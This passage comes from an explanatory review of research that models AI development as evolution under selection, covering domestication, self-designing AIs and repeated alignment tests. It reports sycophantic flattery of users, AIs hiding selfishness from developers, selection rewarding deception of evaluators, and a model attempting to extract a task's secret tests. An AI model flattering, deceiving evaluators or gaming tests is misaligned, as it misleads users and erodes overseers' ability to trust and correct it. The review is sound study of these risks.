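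The comparison with airlines depends on customers recognising harm. Everybody can see that a plane has crashed, but many of GPT-4o's users liked being flattered. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI's many uses and obscure workings make it harder to regulate than aviation. They still see no reason for this to favour selfishness, since breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes. Yet breeders fully controlled their hens' reproduction and still favoured aggressive birds by accident.

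Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that hides its selfishness to avoid being weeded out. They object that this explanation is circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have something to hide. They are right about deliberate deception, but selection can favour behaviour that escapes notice before any selfish plan exists, as it did with Ofria's digital organisms and in Google's run with the accidental penalty.

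A different weakness in Hendrycks's argument is that selection can act only on designs that exist. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) accepts that ruthless strategies would probably win an open contest among intelligent agents drawn from every possible design. But computing is expensive and developers build on earlier work, so they are likely to explore only a tiny fraction of those designs. The first superintelligence would probably be a recognisable descendant of an existing model such as Claude. This makes extreme ruthlessness less likely, though two descendants of the same model could still differ in how strictly they obey the law.

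Domestication is the better description as long as a company can keep a costly safety rule and stay in business. If keeping the rule would mean losing all its customers to rivals, the company still formally chooses its models, but competition determines the choice. Neither side measures how much freedom developers have.

### When AIs design their successors

AIs increasingly help to build the next generation of AIs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AIs do all the designing, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give its successors.

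Genetic mutations are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore replaces mutation with an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing various successors, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If each program designs just one successor, and that successor is less fit than the program itself, average fitness falls no matter how carefully people score the programs. In the Price equation, the transmission term can outweigh the selection term.

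A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The table shows the size of each lineage, starting from one copy of each program.

| Generation | A's descendants | B's descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
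| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 32 |

Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor per generation its "lineage exponent", which is 1 for A and 2 for B. People gave A the higher score, but B's line takes over. So even when people write a fixed score for every program, they don't directly score how good a program is at designing successors, and that ability decides which line wins.

Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which can then produce only further locked copies. Suppose η is 10 per cent and the limit is 2. The unlocked part of the population loses at least a tenth of its offspring to locked lines, so it can grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 grows faster and eventually far outnumbers it.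 Under these conditions, though, nearly all the programs end up as copies that design nothing new.

High fitness is useful only if it reflects what people want. If people reward programs for real ability and also, by mistake, for deceiving evaluators, the same two conditions drive both qualities to their highest reachable levels. Harris assumes here that the two qualities' contributions to fitness add up and that programs inherit them independently. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, the highest reachable fitness might include less of one or both.

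Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators. He accepts that programs could still exploit the tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt to extract a task's secret tests shows that this is a practical problem. Even very good average behaviour may not be enough, because a single rare program could cause a catastrophe.

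The model also leaves out communication between AIs, the merging of designs, and any response by AIs to their rivals or to the people judging them. A program's fitness never depends on which other programs are common, so the model can't produce cycles like the lizards'.

### Repeated alignment tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines what happens when developers repeatedly use an imperfect test to choose which models to build on. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the test and another for its true value to the world. A belief counts as "deceptive" if it improves the test result but has a negative true value, so the word implies no intention to deceive.

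The test samples a model's beliefs and averages their effects. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and in the simplest version their offspring are exact copies. The correlation between test effect and true value, ρ, measures how good the test is. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

At a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider high for a test, about 10 per cent of all beliefs are deceptive. Half of all beliefs, including all the deceptive ones, improve the test score, so removing every belief that lowers it would double the deceptive share to about a fifth. Favouring the very highest scores would help, because at this correlation the beliefs with those scores are less likely to be harmful.

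Eicher ran each setting 50 times. With no correlation, deceptive beliefs made up about 35 per cent of the final population on average, and with a perfect correlation there were none. At a correlation of 0.8, some deceptive beliefs still became permanent, though which ones varied between runs. This is partly luck, because a model passes on all its beliefs together, so a harmful belief can spread if the model's other beliefs score well. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner and had little effect on how many deceptive beliefs remained.

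In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from three groups: good ones that score well, harmful ones that score equally well, and roughly neutral ones with lower scores. When the harmful group supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs made up about 32 per cent at the end. The rise is probably smaller than it looks, because the final figure also counts any neutral-group belief that scores well and does slight harm.

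Random changes to the offspring's beliefs gave selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, they raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but average true value stayed slightly below zero.

Eicher also tested several remedies. Used alone, updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Steadily improving the correlation reduced deception but also lowered test scores, which could hurt a developer commercially if its rivals advertise theirs. Combining both remedies with random changes to beliefs raised true value and cut the deceptive share by about 9 percentage points, with no clear loss in test scores. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so we can't tell whether all three were necessary.

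The simulated beliefs are pairs of numbers and weren't measured in a trained model, so the percentages don't predict how deceptive real AIs will become. A belief's true value also never affects a model's survival in the simulation. Outside the simulation, users complain, companies lose money and developers withdraw models. This gives developers a second chance to remove harmful traits their tests missed, provided somebody notices the harm and can trace it to the model.
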